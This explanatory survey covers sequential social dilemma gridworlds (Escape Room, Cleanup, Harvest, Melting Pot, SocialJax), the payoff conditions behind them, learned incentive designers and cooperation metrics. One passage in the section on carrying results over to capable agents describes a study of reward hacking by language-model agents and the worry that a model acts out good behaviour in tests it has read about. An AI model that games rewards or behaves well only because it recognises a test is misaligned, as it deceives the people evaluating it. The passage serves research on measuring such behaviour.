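# Sequential social dilemma environments as tests of learned incentive mechanisms

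## Social dilemmas, learning agents and incentives

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. Villagers with open access to a forest face one, because each villager profits from felling an extra tree, but the forest degrades if they all fell freely. A sequential social dilemma simulates this conflict over many steps, so cooperation is a pattern of behavior rather than a single choice. Machine learning researchers have built a number of these simulated worlds, mostly gridworlds (maps made of square cells). Escape Room, Cleanup, Harvest and the Melting Pot suite recur from study to study. One use of these worlds is to test learned incentives, which are extra rewards that a program learns to hand out so that self-interested agents cooperate.

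Research on learned incentives has a practical motive. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, expect different owners to train powerful AI agents for their own ends and release them into shared settings such as financial markets and transport. Nobody in such a setting can rewrite everybody else's agent, but an institution might be able to change the agents' rewards.

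### The prisoner's dilemma

In the smallest social dilemma, two players each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. It has four payoffs: R, the reward when both cooperate; P, the punishment when both defect; T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; and S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. In the version used here, R is 3, P is 1, T is 4 and S is 0.

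| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| You defect | 4 (T) | 1 (P) |

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to remember these numbers: defecting earns you 1, and cooperating gives the other player 3. You therefore earn 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Both players can work this out, so they both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

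Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the conditions that make a table like this a dilemma:

- R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 against 1).
- R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited (3 against 0).
- 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 against 4).
- T > R, or P > S, or both. Something makes defection tempting.

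The temptation in the last line comes from greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator, and fear, the wish not to be exploited by a defector. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S, and both equal 1 in the table above. Other games have only one. In Chicken, a lone defector gains but mutual defection is the worst outcome, so there is greed but no fear. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player in Stag Hunt, but a player who doubts the partner may still defect out of fear.

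### From single choices to behaviour over time

Real social dilemmas rarely come down to one choice. A fishing fleet overfishes through thousands of small decisions, and no single cast of the net counts as "defecting". Researchers model this with a Markov game, whose state includes details such as where the agents stand and which apples have grown. At each step, every agent sees part of the state and picks an action. The state and the actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the possible next states.

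A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning the agent begins with a poor policy, tries things out, and adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. What agent $i$ tries to maximise is its expected long-run reward

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

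where $r_i$ is the reward at step $t$, $s_t$ the state, $a_t$ everybody's actions, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agents usually learn independently. Each one treats the others as part of the scenery, even though the others are learning too.

Leibo and colleagues moved the dilemma into this setting by applying the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies instead of actions. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival after two hits. Firing earns no reward, but removing the rival leaves more apples for the other player. Thresholds on the firing rate classify policies that fire often as defecting and those that seldom fire as cooperating. The researchers trained peaceful policies in worlds with plenty of apples and aggressive ones in worlds where apples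 were scarce, then matched them against each other and used their average rewards to estimate R, P, T and S. When the resulting payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

Some versions of Wolfpack, the other game Leibo and colleagues studied, have the same payoff structure as Gathering. In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. When the agents were given larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone, so the larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 32 units by default, but the finding is evidence against assuming that more capable agents will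 always be more cooperative, or always less. The effect depends on the game, and its direction cannot be read from the payoff table.

### More than two players

With five players, a payoff table has five dimensions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, which is easier to read and goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). The horizontal axis is the number of *other* players who cooperate. One line shows your payoff if you cooperate, and another shows your payoff if you defect.

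Write $C(x)$ and $D(x)$ for the heights of those lines when $x$ others cooperate, in a group of $N$. A Markov game, together with a set of policies that count as cooperating and a separate set that count as defecting, is a sequential social dilemma when:

1. mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, $C(N-1) > D(0)$;
2. mutual cooperation beats being exploited, $C(N-1) > C(0)$;
3. fear, greed or both hold. Fear means $D(x) > C(x)$ when few others cooperate, and greed means $D(x) > C(x)$ when many do.

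(Hughes and colleagues index payoffs by the number of cooperators in the group, but this puts their exploited cooperator in a group with zero cooperators. Counting only the other players avoids this problem.) With two players, the conditions are the same as the earlier ones, except that they omit the rule against taking turns. Recent benchmarks such as *SocialJax* (2025) and Guo, Fang and colleagues' *OpenSocialJax* (2026) keep this definition.

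A ten-player prisoner's dilemma from Baumann and colleagues is a good first example to diagram. Each player gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 4. Between these extremes, the payoffs for cooperating and for defecting each rise linearly with the number of cooperators.

| Others who cooperate | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your payoff if you cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
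| Your payoff if you defect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The lines are parallel, with the defection line higher by 1. Fear is the gap at the left end, and greed is the gap at the right. Both lines slope upwards because each cooperator helps everyone else, and the cooperation line ends at 3, above the defection line's starting point of 1. The dilemma is that each player who switches to cooperating raises the group's total payoff by 2 but lowers their own by 1.

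Players drift towards whichever choice pays more, so the number of cooperators falls where the defection line is higher and rises where the cooperation line is higher. In the diagram above, the number of cooperators falls to zero from any starting point. In Stag Hunt, the defection line is higher on the left, where few players cooperate, and lower on the right, where many do, so the group can get stuck at either end. In Chicken, the order is reversed and the players settle on a mixture of cooperation and defection.

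Willis and colleagues object that this definition includes games where the group does best if some players defect. Their own strict version requires every act of cooperation to raise the group's total, whatever the others do. The objection has some force for Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but a group that only cleaned would collect no apples. In such a game, an incentive that made every player cooperate all the time would be a bad one.

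### Incentives and the two-level problem

An incentive function is a learned function that maps what happened in the world to extra rewards for particular agents. Each recipient learns from the sum of these incentives and its environment reward, which comes from the world itself (such as 1 for an apple). *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) distinguishes between arrangements where agents reward each other and those where a central institution rewards all of them.

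In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the agents themselves learn to provide incentives. Each has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which maps its own observation and the other agents' actions to a reward for each of them. The giver adjusts this function to increase its own environment reward, minus a penalty for the rewards it gives away. If cooperation emerges, it does so because rewarding others for cooperating benefited the giver. The paper leaves open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit the others.

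A central incentive designer collects no apples itself, but sets incentives for every agent to raise the group's welfare. It could pay each agent the group's average reward, which would remove the conflict of interest but also weaken the link between what an agent does and what it gets. Yang and colleagues (2021) compare the result to the low productivity that follows when everyone's income is levelled.

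Both arrangements pose a problem with two levels, which mathematicians call bilevel optimisation. For a designer with incentive function $\eta$ it looks like this:

$$\text{upper level:}\quad \max_{\eta}\; W(\eta, \hat\theta) - \text{cost}(\eta)$$

$$\text{lower level:}\quad \hat\theta^i = \arg\max_{\theta^i} V_i(\theta;\, \eta)\quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Here $W$ is the group's welfare and $\hat\theta$ denotes the policies the agents learn. The designer does not set $\hat\theta$ directly. It chooses $\eta$, the agents learn the policies that earn them the most reward under $\eta$, and the designer can judge its choice only after they have learned.

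This delay is a problem for ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same episode. A bonus changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, after many rounds of learning, so the bonus gets no credit for the improvement. In the work of Baumann and colleagues and in both papers by Yang and colleagues, the designer or giver therefore calculates in advance how a bonus will alter the recipients' next learning step and how the altered policies will change the outcome. The resulting gradient is called a meta-gradient because it runs through the recipients' own learning.

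The lower-level problem can also have more than one solution. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a leader whose followers may have several equally good responses to its side payments. They prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point (where no small change helps), assuming that followers break ties in the leader's favour and that no follower's action affects another follower. The second assumption rules out social dilemmas among the followers, so the guarantee does not apply to Cleanup or Harvest.

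### How large a bonus removes the dilemma

In the two-player game, the upper level can be solved by hand. The designer pays a bonus $b$ to each player who cooperates.

| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 + b | 0 + b |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Cooperation beats defection in the left column if 3 + b > 4, and in the right column if b > 1, so any bonus above 1 removes both greed and fear. At exactly 1, the players are indifferent, and the outcome depends on how they break ties. With a bonus of 1.1, two selfish players cooperate, and their total environment reward rises from 2 to 6. Subtracting the 2.2 the designer gives out in bonuses leaves 3.8, which is still more than 2.

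Other schemes require less intervention. If the designer takes 1.1 from a lone defector and gives it to the cooperator, defecting against a cooperator yields 2.9, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.1, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Once both players cooperate, no reward is transferred. The planner that Baumann and colleagues trained on this game learned a similar scheme. It first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation had become common. Defection was rare by then, so punishing it required little intervention. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation was 98.7%, compared with 0.004% without a planner.

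After the planner was switched off and the agents kept learning, cooperation fell to 0.48%. In Stag Hunt, cooperation was still 99.6% after the same change, because mutual cooperation in that game sustains itself once players have reached it.

Sharing rewards can also resolve the dilemma, but group size affects it much more than it affects the bonus. Willis and colleagues ask what fraction of its own payoff a player can keep, with the rest going to the others, if cooperation is to be the best choice. For two players, the fraction must be below three quarters. By the same arithmetic, it must be below one quarter in the ten-player game above. The bonus needed stays just above 1 per cooperator at either size, since the gap between the two lines is still 1.

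A designer in a gridworld has no such table and has to measure the gap between the lines using trained policies. That gap can change with how skilfully the agents cooperate or defect.

### What a gridworld result could predict

Most of these experiments use small networks that learn one game from scratch. Capable agents, such as those built on large language models, start with a great deal of knowledge and may respond to an incentive by reasoning about it. In OpenSocialJax, for instance, language-model agents use written notes to carry what they have learned from one trial to the next. Yang and colleagues argued in 2021 that future AI systems would probably use reinforcement learning to pursue long-term objectives, and would then be the same kind of agent as those in their simulations. Even if they are right about the objectives, the lower level of the problem remains open, because agents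 that learn differently may respond differently to the same incentive.

The most modest claim would be that a mechanism that beats another in Cleanup with small networks also beats it with capable agents. That would be enough for somebody choosing between mechanisms, but the ranking could still change if one mechanism led because it suited a particular learning rule.

A claim about the *size of the effect* is stronger. It implies that a bonus large enough in the gridworld is also large enough elsewhere, or that the incentive recovers the same share of lost welfare. The prisoner's dilemma gives some reason to doubt this, because the necessary bonus depends on exactly how much an agent gains by defecting, and a cleverer agent may find a more profitable way to defect.

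Alternatively, failures in simple environments might carry over to complex ones. Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes this case for single agents: an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple world is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one, though good behaviour in the simple world proves little. For incentive mechanisms, whether a failure carries over may depend on its cause. When Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner, cooperation collapsed because of the payoffs, and any agent that maximised those payoffs one round at a time would also have defected. But a mechanism may also fail because a small network never discovers that cleaning a river makes apples grow, which a language model can read in its instructions.

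The direct way to test whether results carry over to capable agents is to keep the environment and change the agent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with language models in the safety gridworlds. Its prompts leave out the goals, the reward structure and the safety properties, so a model has to explore and cannot act out good behaviour in a test it has read about. Cleanup and Harvest have been in the literature since at least 2018, so a model may have read about them too. The evidence has to settle whether the ranking of the mechanisms, the size of their effects and the ways they fail each carry over to capable agents.

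## The rules of Escape Room, Cleanup, Harvest and Melting Pot

Whether a result carries over to other agents depends first on which game produced it. Researchers often change a game's rules but keep its name. Two studies of "Cleanup" can differ in how many agents play, how fast the river gets dirty, and what harm agents can do to each other. These differences can make the temptation to defect much stronger or weaker.

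### Escape Room

Yang and colleagues introduced Escape Room in their 2020 paper on agents that learn to reward each other. In ER(N, M), each of N agents is at the start, the lever or the door. The door opens only while at least M agents are at the lever, and M is always less than N. At each step, every agent sees where the others are, and all agents simultaneously choose whether to stay or move.

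- An agent that stays where it is gets 0.
- An agent that moves pays 1, and this includes moving to the lever.
- An agent that moves to the door, or is already waiting there, gets 10 if the door is open.
- The episode ends when an agent leaves through the door, or after five steps.

The second rule is worded unclearly in the original, but each agent that pulls the lever must receive a penalty of 1. Yang and colleagues give the best possible total as 9 for ER(2, 1) and 8 for ER(3, 2), which are 10 − 1 and 10 − 2. Under a literal reading of the appendix, moving carries no penalty once M agents are at the lever, so opening the door would carry no penalty, which contradicts these totals.

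On the first step of ER(2, 1), with both agents at the start, the rewards are as follows.

| Your reward | Other agent stays | Other agent goes to the lever | Other agent goes to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| You stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You go to the lever | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| You go to the door | −1 | 10 | −1 |

In Escape Room, an agent that goes to the lever loses 1 whatever the other agent does. An agent gains only by going to the door while the other pulls the lever. If agent A pulls the lever and agent B goes to the door, A finishes with −1 and B with 10. If both go to the door, it stays shut and each loses 1. One of them would then have to lose another 1 by going to the lever to let the other out. If neither moves for five steps, both finish with 0.

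B can solve the problem by giving A slightly more than 1 for pulling. A then does better by pulling than by staying, and B still keeps almost 9. Agents disclose their moves before they choose incentives, so B can reward A only for pulling. The game caps each incentive at 2, which is enough.

ER(3, 2) adds a risk, because an agent that pulls the lever alone loses 1 point of reward and the door stays shut. In ER(5, 3), two agents can leave only if they are at the door on the same step, because the first exit ends the episode.

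Escape Room has no map to learn and no resource that grows or runs out, and the benefit of a pull arrives immediately. The agents still have to divide the labour, because nobody gets out if everybody pulls. Yang and colleagues also built an asymmetric version in which one particular agent has to pull and the other leaves, so the agents don't have to work out who does the work.

### Cleanup

In Cleanup, agents earn reward only by collecting apples in an orchard, at 1 per apple. Waste builds up in a river some distance away. The more waste there is, the fewer apples grow, and above a threshold none grow. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but they aren't collecting apples while they do so. A clean river is therefore a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone but requires a sacrifice from whoever contributes. An agent that collects apples and never cleans is free-riding.

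Write $w$ for the share of river cells that contain waste and $d$ for the share at which growth stops. The chance per step that an apple appears at an empty spot is

$$p(w) = p_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{w}{d}\right)\ \text{ for } w < d, \qquad p(w) = 0\ \text{ for } w \ge d.$$

(*SocialJax* has a more general formula with a second threshold, below which apples grow at the full rate. Yang and colleagues set that threshold to zero, which gives the version above.)

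Hughes and colleagues set $p_{\max} = 0.125$ and let waste cover at most 40% of the river. Their appendix gives the chance of an apple growing as $0.125x$, where $x$ is how saturated the river is with waste. Apples would then grow fastest when the river is dirtiest, which contradicts their description of the game, so a reimplementation should treat $x$ as the unsaturated part. Their episodes begin with the river saturated, so players can't eat until someone removes some of the waste.

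The smaller of Yang and colleagues' two maps has $p_{\max} = 0.5$ and $d = 0.6$, and a new cell of waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step. For a simple example, suppose the river has ten cells, seven of which start with waste, the orchard has four empty spots, and one shot of the beam clears three cells.

| Cells of waste | Chance of an apple at each spot | New apples expected per step |
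|---|---|---|
| 7 (at the start) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (after one shot) | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (after two shots) | 0.42 | 1.67 |

Agent A stands at the river and fires its cleaning beam twice, while agent B waits in the orchard and eats the apples that grow. All the apples grew because of A's cleaning, but A has eaten none. If A walks to the orchard, the river gains about one cell of waste every two steps, so apples stop growing after roughly ten steps. Until then A earns more by eating than by cleaning, but when the apples run out, B loses them too. B has no reason to go to the river as long as A keeps cleaning it.

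Agents in the original game can also punish each other with a fining beam, which takes 50 from the agent it hits, the value of 50 apples, and 1 from the agent that fires it. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an agent loses nothing for a miss, whereas Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the 1 as a penalty for firing. Jaques and colleagues also point to an open-source release of Cleanup and Harvest, on which many later versions build.

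### Versions of Cleanup

Yang and colleagues adapted the open-source code for two agents. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) adapted it for three, five and ten agents in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. They use homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate, to stabilise incentives. The last column of the table applies the growth formula to a river with waste in 30% of its cells.

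| Version | Agents | Map | Steps per episode | Highest apple chance | Waste share that stops growth | Chance of new waste per step | Apple chance at 30% waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | – | – | 0.125 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Yang and colleagues, small | 2 | 7×7 | 50 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Yang and colleagues, large | 2 | 10×10 | 50 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.075 |
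| Dong and colleagues | 3 | 10×10 | 50 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Dong and colleagues | 5 | 25×18 | 100 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 | 48×18 | 100 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.05 | 0.035 |

With the same amount of waste, an apple is eight times as likely to appear at a given spot on the 7×7 map as in the original game. The three-agent game has the same settings as the larger two-agent game. In the five-agent and ten-agent games, new waste arrives a tenth as often, so a 100-step episode adds at most five cells of waste on average, compared with up to 25 in the 50 steps of the 10×10 game. The effect of early cleaning therefore lasts for much of the episode, and the dilemma is more about who goes to the river first than about who stays there.

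The versions also differ in what agents can see and do. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a seven-player version, spelled Clean Up, in a much larger collection of games.

| Version | What an agent sees | Can it turn? | What it can do to other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 15×15 cells | Yes | Fine them 50 at a cost of 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | The whole map | No | Give them rewards of up to 2 |
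| Dong and colleagues | All of the 10×10 map, part of the larger ones | No | Reward or punish them through incentive actions |
| Agapiou and colleagues | 11×11 cells, mostly ahead | Yes | Remove them from the game for 50 steps |

Incentives are easier to learn when agents can see the whole map. An agent in the orchard can watch the river and learn which behaviour is worth rewarding, and a cleaner can see whether its work is producing apples. In the original game, however, Jaques and colleagues show a moment when an agent that has been cleaning cannot see whether any apples have grown. Yang and colleagues make learning easier still by giving the incentive function a list of the agents that have just fired their cleaning beams. The function does not have to detect cleaning in an image, although it still has to infer whether the beam hit any waste.

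Removing rotation leaves fewer actions to learn, but Yang and colleagues argue that it makes the dilemma harder. All agents face upwards, so an agent cannot fire at the river while standing among the apples and has to leave them to the others in order to clean.

Without the fining beam, an agent that is still trying out actions at random cannot accidentally reduce another agent's reward by 50. Learning is therefore less noisy, and any cooperation must come from something other than fines. However, the experiment no longer shows how an incentive scheme behaves when agents can also threaten or harm each other. Dong and colleagues' method still allows a form of punishment, since its incentives can be negative. In this version, the giver incurs a small penalty of 0.1 for each unit of reward or punishment that reaches the recipient.

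The consequences of cleaning come sooner in shorter episodes. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yang and colleagues use, a reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while one 1,000 steps away keeps less than 0.01%.

The number of agents may matter most for incentives. With two agents, the one that eats the apples gets the full benefit of rewarding the cleaner. With five, if one agent rewards the cleaner, three others can also eat the resulting apples, so each apple eater would rather let another provide the reward. Dong and colleagues call this a second-order social dilemma. It cannot arise in Cleanup with two agents, so good results there don't show that an incentive mechanism can solve it.

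### Harvest

Harvest has apples worth 1 but no river. New apples grow near existing ones, and the chance per step that an apple grows back at an empty spot rises with the number of apples within two cells. The apples are a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone can take from and that overuse destroys. Cooperation here means leaving apples alone, whereas in Cleanup it means doing work.

| Apples nearby | Hughes and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Agapiou and colleagues |
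|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Agapiou and colleagues measure distance in a straight line, and the other two count horizontal and vertical steps. At a distance of two, both methods pick out the same twelve cells, so this difference has no effect.)

The last row means that once a patch is empty and has no apples nearby, nothing grows there until the next episode. Hughes and colleagues arranged the apples in regions with links of varying fragility, so a careful agent picks from the dense regions and spares the apples that connect one region to the next.

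In a two-by-two patch of four apples, far from any others, each apple is within two cells of the other three. If agents eat one, the empty spot has three neighbours and, under the original rules, refills with probability 0.05 per step. If they eat two, each empty spot has two neighbours, and the patch gains 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 apples per step on average. The same calculation gives the growth of the whole patch in each version.

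| Apples left in the patch | Growth per step, Hughes and colleagues | Growth per step, Dong and colleagues | Growth per step, Agapiou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An episode of the original game lasts 1,000 steps. A group that always leaves three apples collects about 50 from this patch by the end, while a group that picks every apple right away collects four.

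Two agents, A and B, now share the patch. Each takes an apple, then one of them takes another, so one apple remains. If both leave it, the patch slowly recovers. If A leaves it and B eats it, A gets nothing and the patch is gone anyway. Eating it gives A a certain reward of 1. Agapiou and colleagues point out that an agent on its own would have no reason to eat the last apple unless the episode was nearly over. The incentive to eat it earlier comes from the risk that another agent will.

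The three versions penalize overharvesting very differently. Cutting the patch from three apples to one reduces its growth by a factor of about eight under the Melting Pot rules and about three under the original rules. Under the rules of Dong and colleagues, the patch grows *faster* with one apple left than with three, because each empty spot refills half as quickly but there are three empty spots instead of one. Under these rules, the only serious mistake in such a small patch is to take the last apple. An incentive that teaches agents only to avoid that mistake would do well in their Harvest but could still leave most of the possible apples ungrown in the Melting Pot version.

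### Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of more than 50 games, which its developers at DeepMind call substrates, and more than 250 scenarios. Each scenario tests agents that have already trained in a substrate by adding unfamiliar partners to it. Some of the games are purely competitive and some purely cooperative, but in most the players' interests partly conflict. Version 2.0 supports games in which players have different roles, such as a parent who can reach fruit on trees and a child who cannot.

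An agent in these games usually sees an 11×11 window, with nine rows ahead of it, one behind, and five columns on each side. It receives this view as an 88×88-pixel image. It can walk in four directions and turn left or right, and most games add one or two other actions.

In Clean Up, Agapiou and colleagues replace the fine with a beam that removes the target for 50 steps. Fining another player gains an agent no apples directly, so it makes sense mainly as punishment. But removing a player from the orchard leaves more apples for everyone who remains, so a free-rider has as much reason to fire the beam as a cleaner does. Apples grow best in this version when two of the seven players clean at the same time.

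Commons Harvest, the Melting Pot form of Harvest, has three maps. The open map has no inner walls. The closed map puts apples in rooms with a single entrance, which one agent can guard by firing at any agent that approaches. This makes the shared apples close to private property, so an agent with a room to itself has a strong incentive to harvest slowly. In the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to guard it together, and each relies on the other not to overharvest.

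Allelopathic Harvest has 16 players and combines free-riding with a disagreement about the goal. There are 348 berry plants in three colours, with 116 of each at the start. The chance that a berry ripens in a given step is 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. This chance is 0.00058 at the start and would triple to 0.00174 if every plant had the same colour. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour, but planting takes time away from eating. Half the players get a reward of 2 for eating a red berry, the other half get 2 for a green one, and each player gets 1 for a berry of any other colour. Everyone would gain from a single colour, but the two halves prefer different ones.

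### SocialJax

Melting Pot is slow to train in. Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps and repeated each training run three times, on hardware that few university groups have. *SocialJax*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, reimplements nine of the games in JAX, a programming library that lets thousands of copies of a game run in parallel on a graphics processor. It includes Clean Up and the three Commons Harvest maps. The other five are shorter to describe:

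- Coins has two players and coins in two colours. Any coin earns its collector 1, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2, so the pair loses 1 overall.
- In Coop Mining, a lone miner gets 1 for iron ore. Gold ore pays 8 to each miner but requires them to strike it within three steps of each other. Melting Pot requires exactly two miners for this, and SocialJax allows two to four.
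- In Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among everyone *except* the eater. An orange one costs every agent 0.2.
- In Gift Refinement, a token is worth 1 to the agent that uses it. Giving it away turns it into three, and giving those away turns them into nine, but the first giver profits only if somebody gives something back.
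- In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then confront each other. Mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, exploiting a cooperator 5, and being the exploited cooperator −1. The mix of tokens counts as a mixed choice, so two agents with three "cooperate" tokens for every "defect" token get 2.5 each.

SocialJax is faster only because it runs many copies of an environment at once. With agents acting at random, a single copy of the original Clean Up runs about 2,700 steps per second, and a single SocialJax copy runs 1,100. With 4,096 copies on one graphics processor, SocialJax reaches 610,000. Training is at least 50 times as fast as in the original on the same machine, and up to 140 times as fast in Clean Up. A billion steps of Coins take three hours in SocialJax and about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training library.

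This makes it practical to repeat experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to test ten bonus sizes, with five random seeds for each to check that the outcome is not luck. At the speeds for Coins, those 50 runs take about six days in SocialJax and more than ten months with the faster of the two older set-ups. Incentive research needs repeated runs like these because a designer can find the necessary bonus only by training agents.

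The new games differ from the originals in some details. SocialJax uses different map layouts, and its agents receive an 11×11 grid of numbers encoding what each cell contains, so they do not have to learn to recognise objects from pixels. Its Clean Up also adds no new waste for the first 50 steps. The river is described as clean during that time, but agents trained on their own rewards collected essentially no apples, which suggests that it starts out dirty. The change from pixels to cells is smaller in practice than it sounds, since every academic team in a 2023 Melting Pot contest shrank the images to one pixel per cell before training.

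## How cooperation is measured

An agent playing alone can be scored by the reward it collects, but a group in a social dilemma has no such obvious score. One agent's reward can rise because the others' rewards fell, and a high total for the group doesn't show who earned it, who did the work, or whether any apples will be left later. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, therefore describe a group with four numbers: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. They devised these for the game now known as Harvest, where Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, still uses all four to study agents that share opinions about each other.

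In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $R_i$ is agent $i$'s return, the sum of its rewards over the episode. Researchers average each measure over many episodes.

### Collective return

Efficiency is another name for collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards. Perolat and colleagues divide it by the length of the episode:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

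Their text calls this an average over players, but the formula divides by steps, and Hughes and colleagues repeat both the formula and the description. Wu divides by the number of agents instead, and most papers on incentives plot the plain sum. If ten agents collect 3,200 in 1,000 steps, their score is 3.2, 320 or 3,200, depending on the paper. (Melting Pot normalises its scores so that results from different games can be compared.)

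Collective return rises when agents eat more apples or incur fewer penalties. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, each successful fine lowers collective return by 51 (50 for the target and 1 for the agent that fires). They trained agents that dislike earning less than others. These agents fined the ones that overharvested, which kept the apples growing, but the fines offset a large part of the gain, so apple consumption rose much more than collective return. Apple consumption is the better measure of how well a group manages the orchard, and collective return is the better measure of how well off the agents are.

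Incentives distort the total in the opposite direction. A bonus from outside raises the agents' rewards even if nobody eats an extra apple.

### Equality, and who pays the cleaner

The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N R}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|, \qquad R = R_1 + \dots + R_N.$$

The sum adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair once, and dividing by $NR$ scales the result by the size of the group and its total return. Equality rises when the agents' returns move closer together, whether the poorer agents gain or the richer ones lose. For two agents, the formula reduces to

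$$E = 1 - \frac{|R_1 - R_2|}{2(R_1 + R_2)}.$$

Suppose one agent spends an episode of Cleanup cleaning the river and eats nothing, while the other eats 40 apples. Their equality is 1 − 40/80 = 0.5, the lowest possible value for two agents with non-negative returns. Now suppose the cleaner receives 15 for its work.

| Who pays the 15? | Cleaner's return | Harvester's return | Sum | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
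| Nobody (no payment) | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| An outside designer | 15 | 40 | 55 | 0.77 |
| The harvester | 15 | 25 | 40 | 0.88 |

The agents' actions and the number of apples are the same in all three rows. The rows differ only in which sources of reward they count, so a report of equality or collective return has to state which ones it includes. A researcher can subtract the designer's 15 from the collective return to recover the original 40, but there is no similar correction for equality because the designer is not one of the agents being compared.

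Even when an agent gives the reward, the returns can look like those in the middle row. In their 2020 paper, where agents reward each other, Yang and colleagues penalise the giver's incentive function for the rewards it gives, but not the giver's policy, because the policy does not choose the incentives. In this example, the harvester's policy would still learn from a return of 40 and the cleaner's from 15. The penalty is also small. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues multiply it by 0.0001, so giving away 15 lowers the incentive function's objective by at most 0.0015. This is a reasonable way to train a network, but if the reward were deducted from the harvester's return, only 25 would remain.

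Equality scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. If one agent has everything, the score is $1/N$, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.2 for five and 0.1 for ten. A score of 0.5 is the lowest possible for two agents but a middling result for ten. Yang and colleagues (2021) use a scale for their simulated economy on which 0 means that one agent has all the money. Linearly rescaling the table's scores to match would change 0.50, 0.77 and 0.88 to 0, 0.55 and 0.75.

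The formula also gives misleading scores when returns can be negative, as in the version of Cleanup used in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), where each shot of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's return by 1. Two agents with returns of 30 and −15 have an equality of −0.5, and Gallego reports average scores as low as −0.59. If the group's total is negative, more unequal returns score higher. For example, returns of −10 and −30 give 1.25, while perfect equality gives 1. In one of Gallego's runs, all ten agents cleaned and none ate, so each lost about 287 and equality was 1.00.

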